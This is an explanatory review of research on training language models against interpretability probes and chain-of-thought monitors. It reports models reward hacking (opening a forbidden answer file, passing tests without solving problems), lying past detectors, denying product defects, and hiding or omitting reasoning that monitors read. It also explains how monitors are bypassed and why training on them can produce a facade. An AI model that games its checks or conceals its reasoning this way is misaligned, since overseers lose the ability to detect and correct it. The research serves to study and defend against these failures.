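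The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma. According to Goodfire's summary of the work, *Features as Rewards*, the trained model could therefore earn a better score only by producing different text, not different activations. This blocks one way of getting around the probes but not others. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model, and some of their models still ended up telling lies that it missed.

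The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. If the original made 100 false claims, the 58 that disappeared break down as follows.

| Source of the reduction | False claims removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors unprompted | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in the answer help the model avoid later errors | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions repair individual claims | 13 |

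Only the first 10 come from a change in how the model writes without the probes. The other 48 require the probes to keep running while it answers. Many don't require the training, since Goodfire reports that inserting the untrained model's corrections into its answers already prevented about 25 later errors per hundred. The system caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and of those it corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%.

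Those 10 claims look like modest reshaping. The trained model made about 63 factual claims per answer, as the original did, so it had not just become vaguer. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. But the Gemini set-up that graded the final answers had also labelled the probes' training data. If Gemini tends to mark a certain kind of falsehood as true, the probes would learn the same error and the final grades would not reveal it. Prasad and colleagues audited claims by hand to reduce this risk. They also found that the reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, though they acknowledge that more training might change this.

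### A robot with better scores and no more success

A probe is useful as a reward only if a higher reading means more of what the developer wants. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a study for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested this on Octo, a model that controls robots. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features tracked the task and its stages, and in a small pilot those features correlated with success.

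The researchers then generated several candidate movements at a time and had the robot carry out the one that scored best on these features. The chosen movements scored much higher than random ones. In four simulated episodes, Octo succeeded every time without intervention, three times with the researchers' own sampling method, and once when the features determined the movements. It also succeeded once when the movements were chosen at random.

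Nobody trained the robot model in this test, so its activations could not have adapted to the score. The features were a poor guide to which movement would work. Task completion in the simulator measures conduct independently, but four episodes per method are very few. The sampling method and the feature-guided method had four successes between them in eight episodes. If those successes had fallen at random, the sampling method would have come out at least this far ahead about 24% of the time. The result gives no reason to think the feature score helped, but it doesn't show that the score did harm.

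### Penalties for cheating

Several experiments have compared putting a score in the reward with putting it in the loss, while measuring misconduct separately. In one by Fel and colleagues, a model with 9 billion weights had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range that contained the target, and the model was instructed not to open a file that held the exact answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated this behavior, and by the end the model solved 96 to 98% of the puzzles without opening the file.

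The researchers could count how often a model opened the forbidden file without relying on the probe. Their "honest" solutions were honest only in the sense that the model had not opened the file, since it could have learned instead that the target was always the lowest number in the range. The change carried over to chess puzzles, which the model had never trained on and which had a similar forbidden file. Models trained with the penalty opened that file in at most 0.4% of attempts, compared with 99% after ordinary training.

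Fel and colleagues made a similar comparison for harmful answers. They used a Mistral model and a Llama model stripped of its tendency to refuse. A separate grader scored how harmful each answer was, from 0 to 1. In the table, a probe's ranking score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful answer above a random safe one.

| Task | Measure | Before | Score as reward | Score in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
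| Number puzzles | Attempts that open the file | 15% | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Number puzzles | Original probe's accuracy | 98% | 87–90% | 57% |
| Harmful answers (Mistral) | Harmfulness | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Harmful answers (Mistral) | Original probe's ranking score | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Harmful answers (Llama) | Harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Harmful answers (Llama) | Original probe's ranking score | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

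Behavior improved in every case, but the original probe became far less reliable when gradients passed through it. On the puzzles, its accuracy fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the model had stopped opening the file. A failing probe therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is misbehaving. A new probe fitted to the trained model's activations was right 97 to 98% of the time on the puzzles, so the overseer would have needed to replace the original probe.

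The harmfulness figures don't isolate the effect of gradients, because the reward came from a different kind of probe that read a frozen copy of the model. Fel and colleagues also ran those experiments only once per setting. The models trained on the reward refused 14 to 20% of safe requests, against 2 to 10% for the models with the probe in the loss. With much longer training, the reward-trained models drifted into moralising passages and repeated refusals, which still scored low on harmfulness, so tracking harmfulness alone would have missed the problem. A closer comparison supports the result for monitoring. When Fel and colleagues used the same probe as a reward instead of in the loss, its ranking score stayed at 0.84 to 0.86.

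Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, kept a penalty in place for longer. Their model, with 20 billion weights, worked on programming problems in an environment with known flaws that let it pass the tests without solving the problems. Before the model began to cheat, they built a monitor of its hidden states using examples written by another model. They then tested the monitor on 553 responses from a later version of the model that did cheat. It flagged all 278 responses that cheated and 14 of the 275 that didn't.

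The ordinary reward gave up to 1 point for correct format and 4 for passing the tests. In the runs with a penalty, each flagged word or piece of a word reduced the reward by 4 points, and a heavily flagged response lost the 4 points for passing. Cheating stayed near zero for all 720 training steps in all three runs. These models also solved more new problems honestly than models trained without the monitor. A simple linear probe did about as well. A cruder score, based on the difference between average activations, flagged ordinary text too, and its run stopped early after the reward fell to zero.

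Putting the monitor's score in the loss was less dependable than reward training. Cheating stayed low for roughly 300 steps and then returned in all three runs. With a variant of the monitor, cheating stayed near zero in two of three runs. By step 720, none of the monitors used in the loss flagged any of the known cheats at its original threshold, even in the runs where cheating had stayed low. After reward training, the monitors still flagged nearly all of the known cheats.

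Ustaomeroglu and Qu used fixed rules to detect known exploits in the final code, and tested the models on 1,061 problems that no run had trained on. This check doesn't depend on the hidden states, but it catches only the tricks its rules cover. In a separate experiment, they adjusted the activations of a finished model to stop it cheating. A reviewing model found that some answers merely returned the expected test outputs, which the rules didn't count as an exploit.

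A monitor that catches every known cheat also has a detection rate well above the one at which Cundy and Gleave's models became deceptive. These good results for rewards might not hold with a weaker monitor.

### Penalising use and not presence

Sometimes a developer wants a model to keep a concept but not act on it. A model can't refuse harmful requests unless it recognises them, and a model that screens job applications may register an applicant's gender as long as this doesn't affect its decision. Fel and colleagues therefore also penalise how much a model's output relies on a concept. One version of the penalty is

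(sensitivity × presence)²,

where presence is how strongly the concept appears in the activations and sensitivity is how much the output would change with it. If presence is 2 and sensitivity 0.5, the penalty is 1. If the output stops depending on the concept, sensitivity drops to 0 and so does the penalty, while the concept remains readable. But the penalty is also 0 if the concept disappears from the activations, so the formula doesn't guarantee that a probe will still work.

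Both results occurred in a test with pictures of birds. Every water bird in the training pictures appeared against water and every land bird against land, so an image model could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. The test pictures included both matched and swapped backgrounds, and an ordinary model got only 51.6% right on the worst combination of bird and background. Penalties on the use of the background raised this to between 93 and 97.7%, so all the penalized models passed this direct test of behavior. The original background probe remained almost perfectly accurate after a penalty on sensitivity alone, but fell to near chance under the most accurate penalties.

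The harder test concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Training on pairs of answers had made a language model more sycophantic, but fewer than 1% of the training examples looked sycophantic to a judge, so removing suspicious examples helped very little. The penalty on use kept sycophancy near its earlier level while the model gained almost all the abilities the training was meant to teach, and it worked in models of up to 32 billion weights. The researchers measured sycophantic behavior by asking factual questions, insisting that the model's answers were wrong and counting how often it gave in.

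This penalty was part of the loss, yet the original sycophancy probe's ranking score fell only from 0.981 to 0.931. So a gradient from an internal signal doesn't always ruin the probe. The effect seems to depend on whether training lowers the probe's reading or the model's reliance on what the probe measures.

### Editing activations during training

The remaining approach changes the activations without scoring them. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. As *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it, the method removes labelled concepts from a model's activations while the model trains on a new task. If z is the activation and v is a direction of length 1 that stands for the concept, the standard way to remove it is

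z′ = z − (z·v)v.

If z = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), removing the part of z along v leaves (0, 4). Training then can't use that part to improve the model's answers.

Such an edit can remove a useful concept. A hospital's image model might need to recognise chest drains even though it shouldn't use them to diagnose a collapsed lung. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* proposes keeping the concept and altering the weight updates so that training doesn't link it to the answer. Its method also finds the concept's direction from how training changes the weights, without anyone labelling the concept first.

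A developer can also add a concept during training instead of removing it, which makes training less likely to build the concept into the weights. Fel and colleagues tried this with sycophancy, and it worked better than filtering the data but not as well as their penalty on using the concept.

They also tested removal on the bird pictures. When the lower layers stayed frozen, removing the background concept worked nearly as well as training on a balanced set of pictures, but it worked less well when the whole network could change. In one such test, removal at a middle layer reduced the accuracy of simple background probes to about chance, but a more flexible probe could still read the background almost perfectly, and simple probes could read it again within two layers. A developer who edits one layer still has to test the finished model's answers, because the rest of the network may still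 contain and use the concept.

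## Training and the chain of thought

Besides probing a model's activations, developers read its chain of thought to catch misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that this can work far better than watching only the model's actions and outputs. How much developers can trust the chain of thought depends on why models write it and how training affects it.

### Why hard problems leave a written trace

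A transformer produces each word by passing information up through a stack of layers. A result from a high layer can reach a lower one only through the word the model writes, which the next pass takes in. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each layer can complete one step of an argument in which every step depends on the last. The model can complete an 80-step argument in a single pass, but a 500-step argument takes at least seven, so it has to write something down between passes. Real layers don't divide the work this neatly, but every ordinary transformer has a limit of this kind.

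Korbak and colleagues base their working-memory argument on this limit. They expect people to be able to follow what a model writes, because models first learn from human writing and mostly keep using words in their usual senses. Many of the most serious things an AI agent could do, such as copying itself to an outside computer unnoticed, would probably take enough planning to leave a written trace.

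But a model might write down only the harmless part of its reasoning and compute the rest internally. It is also unknown whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. An agent that already controls a company's payments could do great damage in one short step.

Korbak and colleagues think monitors can still catch otherwise unnoticed misconduct on easier tasks, where models write out their reasoning only by habit, but they warn that harmless-looking reasoning on such tasks is not strong evidence of safety. Reading the reasoning can also help researchers notice that a model has memorised a test, failed because of a broken tool, or recognised that it was being tested. A monitor that raises many false alarms may still be useful if the developer can easily discard a flagged attempt and ask for another.

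### What the text can leave out

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. It often doesn't, as the title of Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) indicates. Anwar and colleagues cite studies in which the chain of thought omitted something that had influenced the answer, or justified a decision after the fact. For example, if a prompt hints that the answer is B, the model might choose B and defend it without mentioning the hint.

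Anwar and colleagues also cut chains of thought short to find passages that shifted the probability of the model's final answer by at least ten percentage points. On a set of very hard science questions, only 41.9% of the chains of thought written by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, contained such a passage. For a smaller model making ethical judgements, the figure was 15%. A chain without one isn't necessarily false, since many small steps may have added up, or the answer may have been clear from the start. But an overseer can't assume that a sentence that looks decisive had a large effect on the answer.

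A monitor can be useful even when the chain of thought is far from fully faithful. Similarly, an owner can learn from a mechanic's form that the mechanic fitted the wrong part, even if the form omits how he diagnosed the fault. Losing the part of the reasoning that reveals misconduct is a more serious problem. Korbak and colleagues caution that training directly on the text may make it less faithful, so penalising suspicious reasoning can remove mentions of misconduct without stopping the misconduct itself. Even showing the text to customers could give a company that fears bad publicity or lawsuits a reason to make the reasoning look safe.

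### Training for brevity

Long reasoning is expensive to produce, so developers have a reason to train models to write less. Anwar and colleagues tested what this does to the record. They had GPT-OSS-120B answer each science question eight times and gave 1 point for a correct answer. When all eight were correct, they also subtracted a penalty for length:

penalty = (length − median length)/(longest length − median length).

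Answers at or below the median length lost no points, and the longest answer lost one point. If the median were 400 words and the longest answer 1,000, a 700-word answer would lose half a point.

Another language model then scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 on the two measures that Emmons and colleagues had used, legibility (how easy it is to follow) and coverage (how complete it is). The monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two scores, so a chain of thought with a legibility of 4 and a coverage of 3 gets √12, or about 3.46.

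| Questions | Before | After 100 training steps | After 200 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

On the science questions, the average chain of thought shrank from 71 sentences to 24. The score fell by only 0.31 points out of 4, so most of the reasoning was still there. On all three sets, though, the drop was larger after 200 steps than after 100. The share of chains with a passage that shifted the answer also fell, from 41.9% to 37.4%, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

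The developers did not reward or penalise the content of the chain of thought, but the training did put pressure on its length. This is like an owner asking mechanics for shorter repair forms, who isn't asking them to hide anything but will still learn less from the forms.

Other kinds of training might have the opposite effect. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines whether reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers makes reasoning easier to monitor as a side effect.

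### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues propose a separate stage of training to restore what the text has lost. The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the reward for each attempt is their estimate of the mutual information between reasoning and output:

[log p(output after its own reasoning) − log(average p over all the reasoning texts)] ÷ length of the output,

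where p is the probability that the model gives to the output.

Suppose there are four attempts, and the output of one has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the reasoning from the other three. The average is 0.25, so the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If the reasoning in all four attempts were the same vague promise to solve the problem carefully, the output would be equally probable after each, and the reward would be 0.

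A model could raise its average reward by improving chains that were already informative. To prevent this, the program caps the reward so that roughly the top quarter of chains for each prompt all receive the same amount. Training then has to improve the less informative chains.

With this reward alone, the model could turn its vague phrases into a private code, in which "let me think" led to honest code and "let me see" led to a cheat. The chi-squared penalty on changes in what a given text leads to makes this costly. In its usual form, the divergence is

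Σ (new probability − old probability)²/old probability.

Suppose a chain of thought used to lead to honest code 90% of the time and to a cheat 10% of the time. If it now leads to each half the time, the divergence is 0.4²/0.9 + 0.4²/0.1, or about 1.78. If the split moves only to 85% and 15%, the divergence is about 0.03. The developer sets a limit on the divergence (0.4 in the programming experiment), and the program increases the penalty's weight whenever the model exceeds it.

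The reward adjusts only how the model writes its reasoning, and the penalty adjusts only how it writes the output that follows. The training uses no monitor and no examples labelled as misconduct. Anwar and colleagues leave these out because, they argue, developers can't list every kind of misconduct in advance, and a model can't learn to get around a monitor that played no part in its training. They concede that no training objective can guarantee a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning.

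When applied to the model trained for brevity, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on the science questions and kept 80.2% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% of the lost monitorability. These results only weakly support the method, because simply rewarding longer reasoning did about as well in this experiment.

### Repairing a model that concealed its failures

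The programming experiment is a better test. Anwar and colleagues took the small Qwen programming model whose reasoning had become a poor guide to its code, and trained copies of it in several ways. They then tested whether a separate monitor, not used in the training, could identify the cheats from the reasoning alone.

| Training | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that solve the problem | Cheats the monitor catches | Other attempts it flags |
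|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Reward for informative reasoning, no penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Reward for informative reasoning, with penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With the full method, the monitor caught 37.4% of cheats instead of 1.4%, and false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The copy trained to write longer reasoning produced texts of almost the same length, but the monitor caught 3.9% of its cheats. The extra words therefore explain little of the improvement.

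The penalty on changed meanings also made the monitor more accurate. Without it, the monitor caught more than half of the cheats but also flagged a fifth of the other attempts. In a thousand attempts, it would flag about 58 cheats and 179 other attempts, so three in four flags would be wrong. With the penalty, it would flag about 99 cheats and 29 other attempts.

The repair had a drawback that the monitoring figures don't show. The share of attempts that neither solved the problem nor cheated rose from 2.5% at the start to 24.8% after the full training. In these attempts, the code presumably failed a visible test. An open failure is better than a disguised one, but a customer would still have to fix the code.

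### Less cheating or clearer reasoning?

The monitor missed far fewer cheats after the repair, partly because the model cheated less and partly because its reasoning revealed more of the cheating. Per thousand attempts, the monitor missed 851 of the starting model's 863 cheats and 167 of the repaired model's 266.

If the model had cheated less but its reasoning had stayed as uninformative as before, the monitor would have missed 262. By that calculation, less cheating, which is reshaping, accounts for 86% of the fall from 851 to 167. If the reasoning had improved first and the cheating had stayed at 863, the monitor would have missed 540, and less cheating would account for only 55% of the fall. The two effects multiply, so there is no single correct split, but reshaping accounts for more than half of the fall either way.

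The monitor may have caught a higher share of cheats after training partly because the training eliminated mostly the best-hidden ones, not because the model described the rest more openly. The training's effect also depended on skills the model already had. Swapping reasoning between the two models showed that the starting model could already turn the right reasoning into correct code, so the training mainly had to make it write that kind of reasoning.

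A customer-support model that had learned to deny defects in the company's products, and to reveal less of this in its reasoning, shows a similar mixture. Training cut its denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the conversations in which the product had a defect, and the share of denials that a monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. In a thousand such conversations, undetected denials would fall from about 336 to 17. The reasoning stayed the same length. Rewarding only length also reduced denials, but mainly because the model refused to answer two-thirds of the time.

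The clearest case of exposure comes from a model that nobody had first taught to conceal anything. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests and had monitors predict from partial reasoning whether its answer would be safe. On one set, SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 21.9% before training to 22.8% after. But the model's reasoning gave somewhat better warning of them, as one monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers, rose from 64.5% to 69.8%. On the other two sets, unsafe answers became less common as well.

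All of these results come from single answers by fairly small or older models, not from agents that work for hours. Anwar and colleagues say more research is needed to establish whether the gains persist with further training.

### How well models control the text

A chain of thought is less trustworthy if the model can control what appears in it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported encouraging results. The company tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks, each of which combined a problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lower case or avoid certain words. The models' compliance rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. According to *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the paper behind the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed only 5% of such instructions, which included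 solving a genetics problem without writing "chromosome".

The models had usually understood the instruction. Many noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it, then continued to do so. Larger models had somewhat more control, but all of them had less when they reasoned for longer. The models complied only slightly more when researchers told them that someone was monitoring them.

OpenAI acknowledges that following odd instructions is only a proxy for the behavior overseers worry about. A model that can't stick to lower case for a thousand words might still leave out one fact. The company concluded that models' control over their chain of thought was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, and promised to report the measure for future models.

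OpenAI's less encouraging study of November 2026 found that training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning, as reinforcement learning can. In March it had reported the opposite for reinforcement learning, when a small mathematics model's control fell more than tenfold during training. That result came from one model with 7 billion weights, so it may not apply to the much larger models that companies sell.

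Newer models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This is one sign of the weakening that AISI describes. The newer models still have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without being told to.

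A model's usual behavior may differ from what it is capable of. Anwar and colleagues point to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information if instructed. They suggest that developers track how readily models write out their reasoning by default, as well as whether the models can suppress information.

### Solving problems without writing

A model's poor control over its chain of thought offers little reassurance if the model can reason without writing one. AISI tested this by having models solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before could solve problems that would take longer than about six minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, and the model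 takes less time.

OpenAI's November study linked this ability to better base models, meaning those with lower *perplexity*, which indicates that a model predicts text better. If a model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and urged all leading developers to publish measurements of both for their models. Newer models tend to be better at many things at once, so the correlation alone can't show that better prediction causes unwritten reasoning. If it does, the problem will be hard to avoid, because better prediction is the main thing developers seek from initial training.

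A model's design also matters. draganover cites a news report that Astra is a *looped transformer*, which sends information through the same layers several times before writing each word. If the 80-layer model in the earlier example ran through its layers four times, it could complete 320 steps before writing each word instead of 80. The 500-step argument would then take two passes instead of seven, and much less of it would have to appear in the text.

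OpenAI's own tests found that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models, according to the company's published safety documentation, quoted in the post *Astra is hard to monitor*. This caused some embarrassment. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. That paper recommended that developers publish monitorability results and consider them before adopting a design whose reasoning people can't read. OpenAI published the result and released the model.

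The March finding and the later ones are compatible because they concern different abilities. A person who can't tell a convincing lie may still do long division in their head. The later findings limit how much reassurance developers can take from poor control. OpenAI had warned in March that monitorability could also decline in other ways. Problems that take people days probably still require written working. AISI considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

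### Reasoning that developers graded by accident

OpenAI has a policy of not grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic have both graded them by mistake, and their disclosures are the best evidence of how hard it is to follow such a policy.

A technical error at Anthropic let the reward function see the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research. The same error had gone unnoticed in two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A different error had also exposed the chain of thought in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training.

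Redwood thinks that checking 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain the reasoning, the chance that none of 100 random inputs contains it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about one in 4,000. The same check would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding the smaller error. Redwood also suggests changing only the chain of thought and seeing whether the reward changes, which tests the grader rather than the model.

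In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding such mistakes. OpenAI then disclosed its own in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. A new automated search had found that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, but said it couldn't rule out effects harder to measure. It kept its policy and began improving its internal checks.

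Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined the evidence for that conclusion. Access to the reasoning had made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores had stayed about the same through the affected training. When OpenAI repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, its monitorability score was again unaffected. The reviewer wrote that the investigation removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

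The remaining concern is that training may have suppressed rare but important statements. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down only then. That would be 15 attempts in a million (the review gives 150, an arithmetic error). Training might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, and the general monitorability score would hardly change. The review puts the chance that training suppressed such disturbing statements at perhaps 3%. It could not be more definite because a tiny share of a very large run may still be a lot of training, and OpenAI treats the scale of its training as a commercial secret.

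Accidental grading of the chain of thought may not be the main source of pressure on it. Redwood points out that developers train new models partly on text from older ones, so a new model can inherit reasoning that earlier training has already distorted. Training on outputs can also change the reasoning that precedes them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that this is largely why Anthropic's models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, since they sometimes do their thinking in the answer itself, which is meant to be graded. Some earlier Claude models had more control over their reasoning text than recent ones, and Chen, McCarthy and colleagues guess in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* that Anthropic may have put the earlier models' reasoning under training pressure. Neither guess has been tested in a controlled experiment. If Redwood is right, a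 chain of thought could become less informative even if the developer never grades it.

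## The argument that training pressure produces a facade

Many AI safety researchers think developers should never train a model on the signals they use to inspect it, because they expect the model to end up looking better without behaving better. The experiments with probes and chains of thought gave mixed results. It is easier to see how those results bear on the argument if we split it into four premises:

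1. Training rewards whatever improves the record.
2. There is a bypass, so the record can improve while the model's conduct stays the same.
3. Training finds the bypass more easily than it finds better conduct.
4. Nothing else reveals the difference to the overseer.

If training rewards a good record, and the model learns to make the record look good before it learns to behave better, the result is a facade. An overseer with no other evidence of how the model behaves will mistake the facade for reform.

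### The case for leaving the signals alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, argued in 2022 that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," he wrote. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be real, but the developer can't use the detector to tell how much.

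In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". His rule is to train only on a model's output, and not on what a developer sees when inspecting how the model produced it, because that inspection is how the developer finds out that the model is misbehaving. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes quotes Mowshowitz in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and agrees with him about language models.

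The concern applies even when training reduces deception. Suppose a developer makes 100 models, of which 30 are deceptive, and a probe that wasn't used in training catches 27 of those, so three go into use. If the developer trains on the probe instead, perhaps only ten models are deceptive, but the probe now catches only two of them. Eight deceptive models then go into use, even though training cut the total by two-thirds. Developers still have a strong commercial reason to train on the probe, because otherwise they have to repair or discard the 27 models it catches.

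### Whether the pressure reaches what the overseer reads

Training rewards a better record only if developers use the record in training, and reading a probe doesn't by itself create that pressure. When developers do train on a probe's reading, they may put pressure on the model's answers, on the activations the probe reads, or on both.

Byrnes thinks a differently designed AI could keep training pressure off the part that the overseer reads. His example is the distress people feel out of compassion when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. On his account, the brain's reward system is responding to a belief inside a learned model of the world, much as a probe would. Yet people don't generally escape this distress by learning to believe that their friends are fine.

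Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs when they predict events badly and desires according to reward. The reward system reads the beliefs but doesn't directly rewrite them. The owner of the bicycle workshops would be in a similar position if he paid mechanics according to a brake gauge that only its manufacturer could adjust.

The mechanics might still learn which bicycles to keep away from the gauge. Byrnes made a similar concession in a note of 13 February 2026. Suppose one deceptive plan would set off a probe and another wouldn't. Nothing in his design pushes the system to come up with the second plan, but if it happens to try that plan and earns a reward, it will repeat it. It might also reach the second plan gradually, if plans that partly avoid the probe earn slightly more reward than those that set it off.

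Language models don't have separate stores for beliefs and desires. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested using gradient routing, a method that limits which weights a training signal can change, so that a probe's reward would alter only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter added that such weights may not exist, and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model less capable. Byrnes also says that human social instincts are less reliably kind than his diagram suggests. His reply therefore proposes research and doesn't support training today's language models on probes.

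A probe on a frozen copy of the model gives developers part of the same protection, but some models in the lie-detector experiment still learned to tell lies that the probe missed.

### Whether a bypass exists and training can reach it

Almost every record captures less than the conduct it stands for, which makes a bypass possible. Leakage in concept bottlenecks showed that a bypass can remain possible even when designers try to prevent it. Byrnes allows one exception, in which people understand a model so thoroughly that no bad thought could go undetected, but he calls this a long shot.

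A bypass can exist but never come up during training. When a probe's score is used only as a reward, training can reinforce a bypass only after the model has produced it or something close to it. Suppose a model does so by chance once in a million attempts. A training run of 100,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of including at least one example, while a run of ten million should include about ten.

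Small experiments may therefore make reward training look safer than it would be at a large company's scale. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's reward penalty worked for 720 training steps, but the model might have learned to bypass it in the next ten thousand.

### Whether the bypass is easier than better conduct

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disputes the claim that a model trained against a probe will learn to defeat the probe before it learns to behave properly. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, generally finds whichever solution is easiest to learn. The probe has to be extremely robust if defeating it is the only way to do well at the task, but if the model could also do well by behaving properly, defeating the probe only has to be harder than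 learning to behave properly.

The KL penalty on drift from the starting model lets us put numbers on this. Suppose each answer earns a fixed reward, and call the extra reward for a hidden cheat over an honest solution d. If training runs until it can gain nothing more, then

odds of a hidden cheat after training = odds before × e^(d/β),

where the odds compare hidden cheats with honest solutions and β is the price of drift. Take a model that solves a problem honestly in 10% of attempts and cheats undetectably in 0.1%, so that the odds are 1 to 100. If both earn the same reward, the odds don't change. Training removes the visible cheats, and honest solutions remain a hundred times as common as hidden cheats. But if a hidden cheat earns 0.5 more and β is 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 148, and hidden cheats outnumber honest solutions by three to two.

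A bypass that starts out rare has to earn considerably more reward than good conduct to overtake it. The main experiments fit this pattern. In the lie-detector study, undetected lies earned twice as much reward as the truth, and reinforcement learning with weak detectors produced mostly lies. In Fel and colleagues' number puzzles, honest solutions could earn the full reward, and a penalty nearly eliminated the cheating. The two studies differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

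The formula gives no reassurance when a developer puts a probe's score in the loss, because gradients can then lower the score of the same dishonest answer, however rare hidden cheats were at the start. Some of Nanda's readers worried more about using the score as a reward. One guessed that rewards would do more damage because they would teach the model to avoid probes in general, whereas gradients through one probe would probably break only that probe. Fel and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since their original probe kept most of its accuracy when its score was used only as a reward.

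Goodfire, the company behind the experiment on factual accuracy, also wants developers to avoid working against gradient descent. Its paper *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a model trained on text in which someone does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. The model gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate all the time. Goodfire's researchers used a sparse autoencoder to split the resulting change into labelled parts, including arithmetic, pirate speech, an encouraging tone and sentences opening with "So". Under "intentional design", a developer would select the arithmetic part and train only on that.

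Deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the training text still rewards pirate speech and the model learns another way to produce it. Goodfire says that other algorithms do let a developer choose, and groups them under the principle of "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients). It reports that some of these methods have held up under substantial training. Its reward probe on a frozen copy of the model lasted through billions of words and word-pieces.

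Critics reply that a developer can choose between the parts of an update only if the labels are correct and cover everything that matters. Otherwise, the training pressure shifts to parts that are unlabelled or mislabelled. Goodfire partly agrees, saying that present methods shape only fairly simple behaviors, that existing tools miss some of the structure in a model's activations, and that the meaning of a model's parts can drift during training. It is easier to check whether a model still talks like a pirate than whether deception a developer tried to remove has moved elsewhere in the model.

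### Whether another check survives

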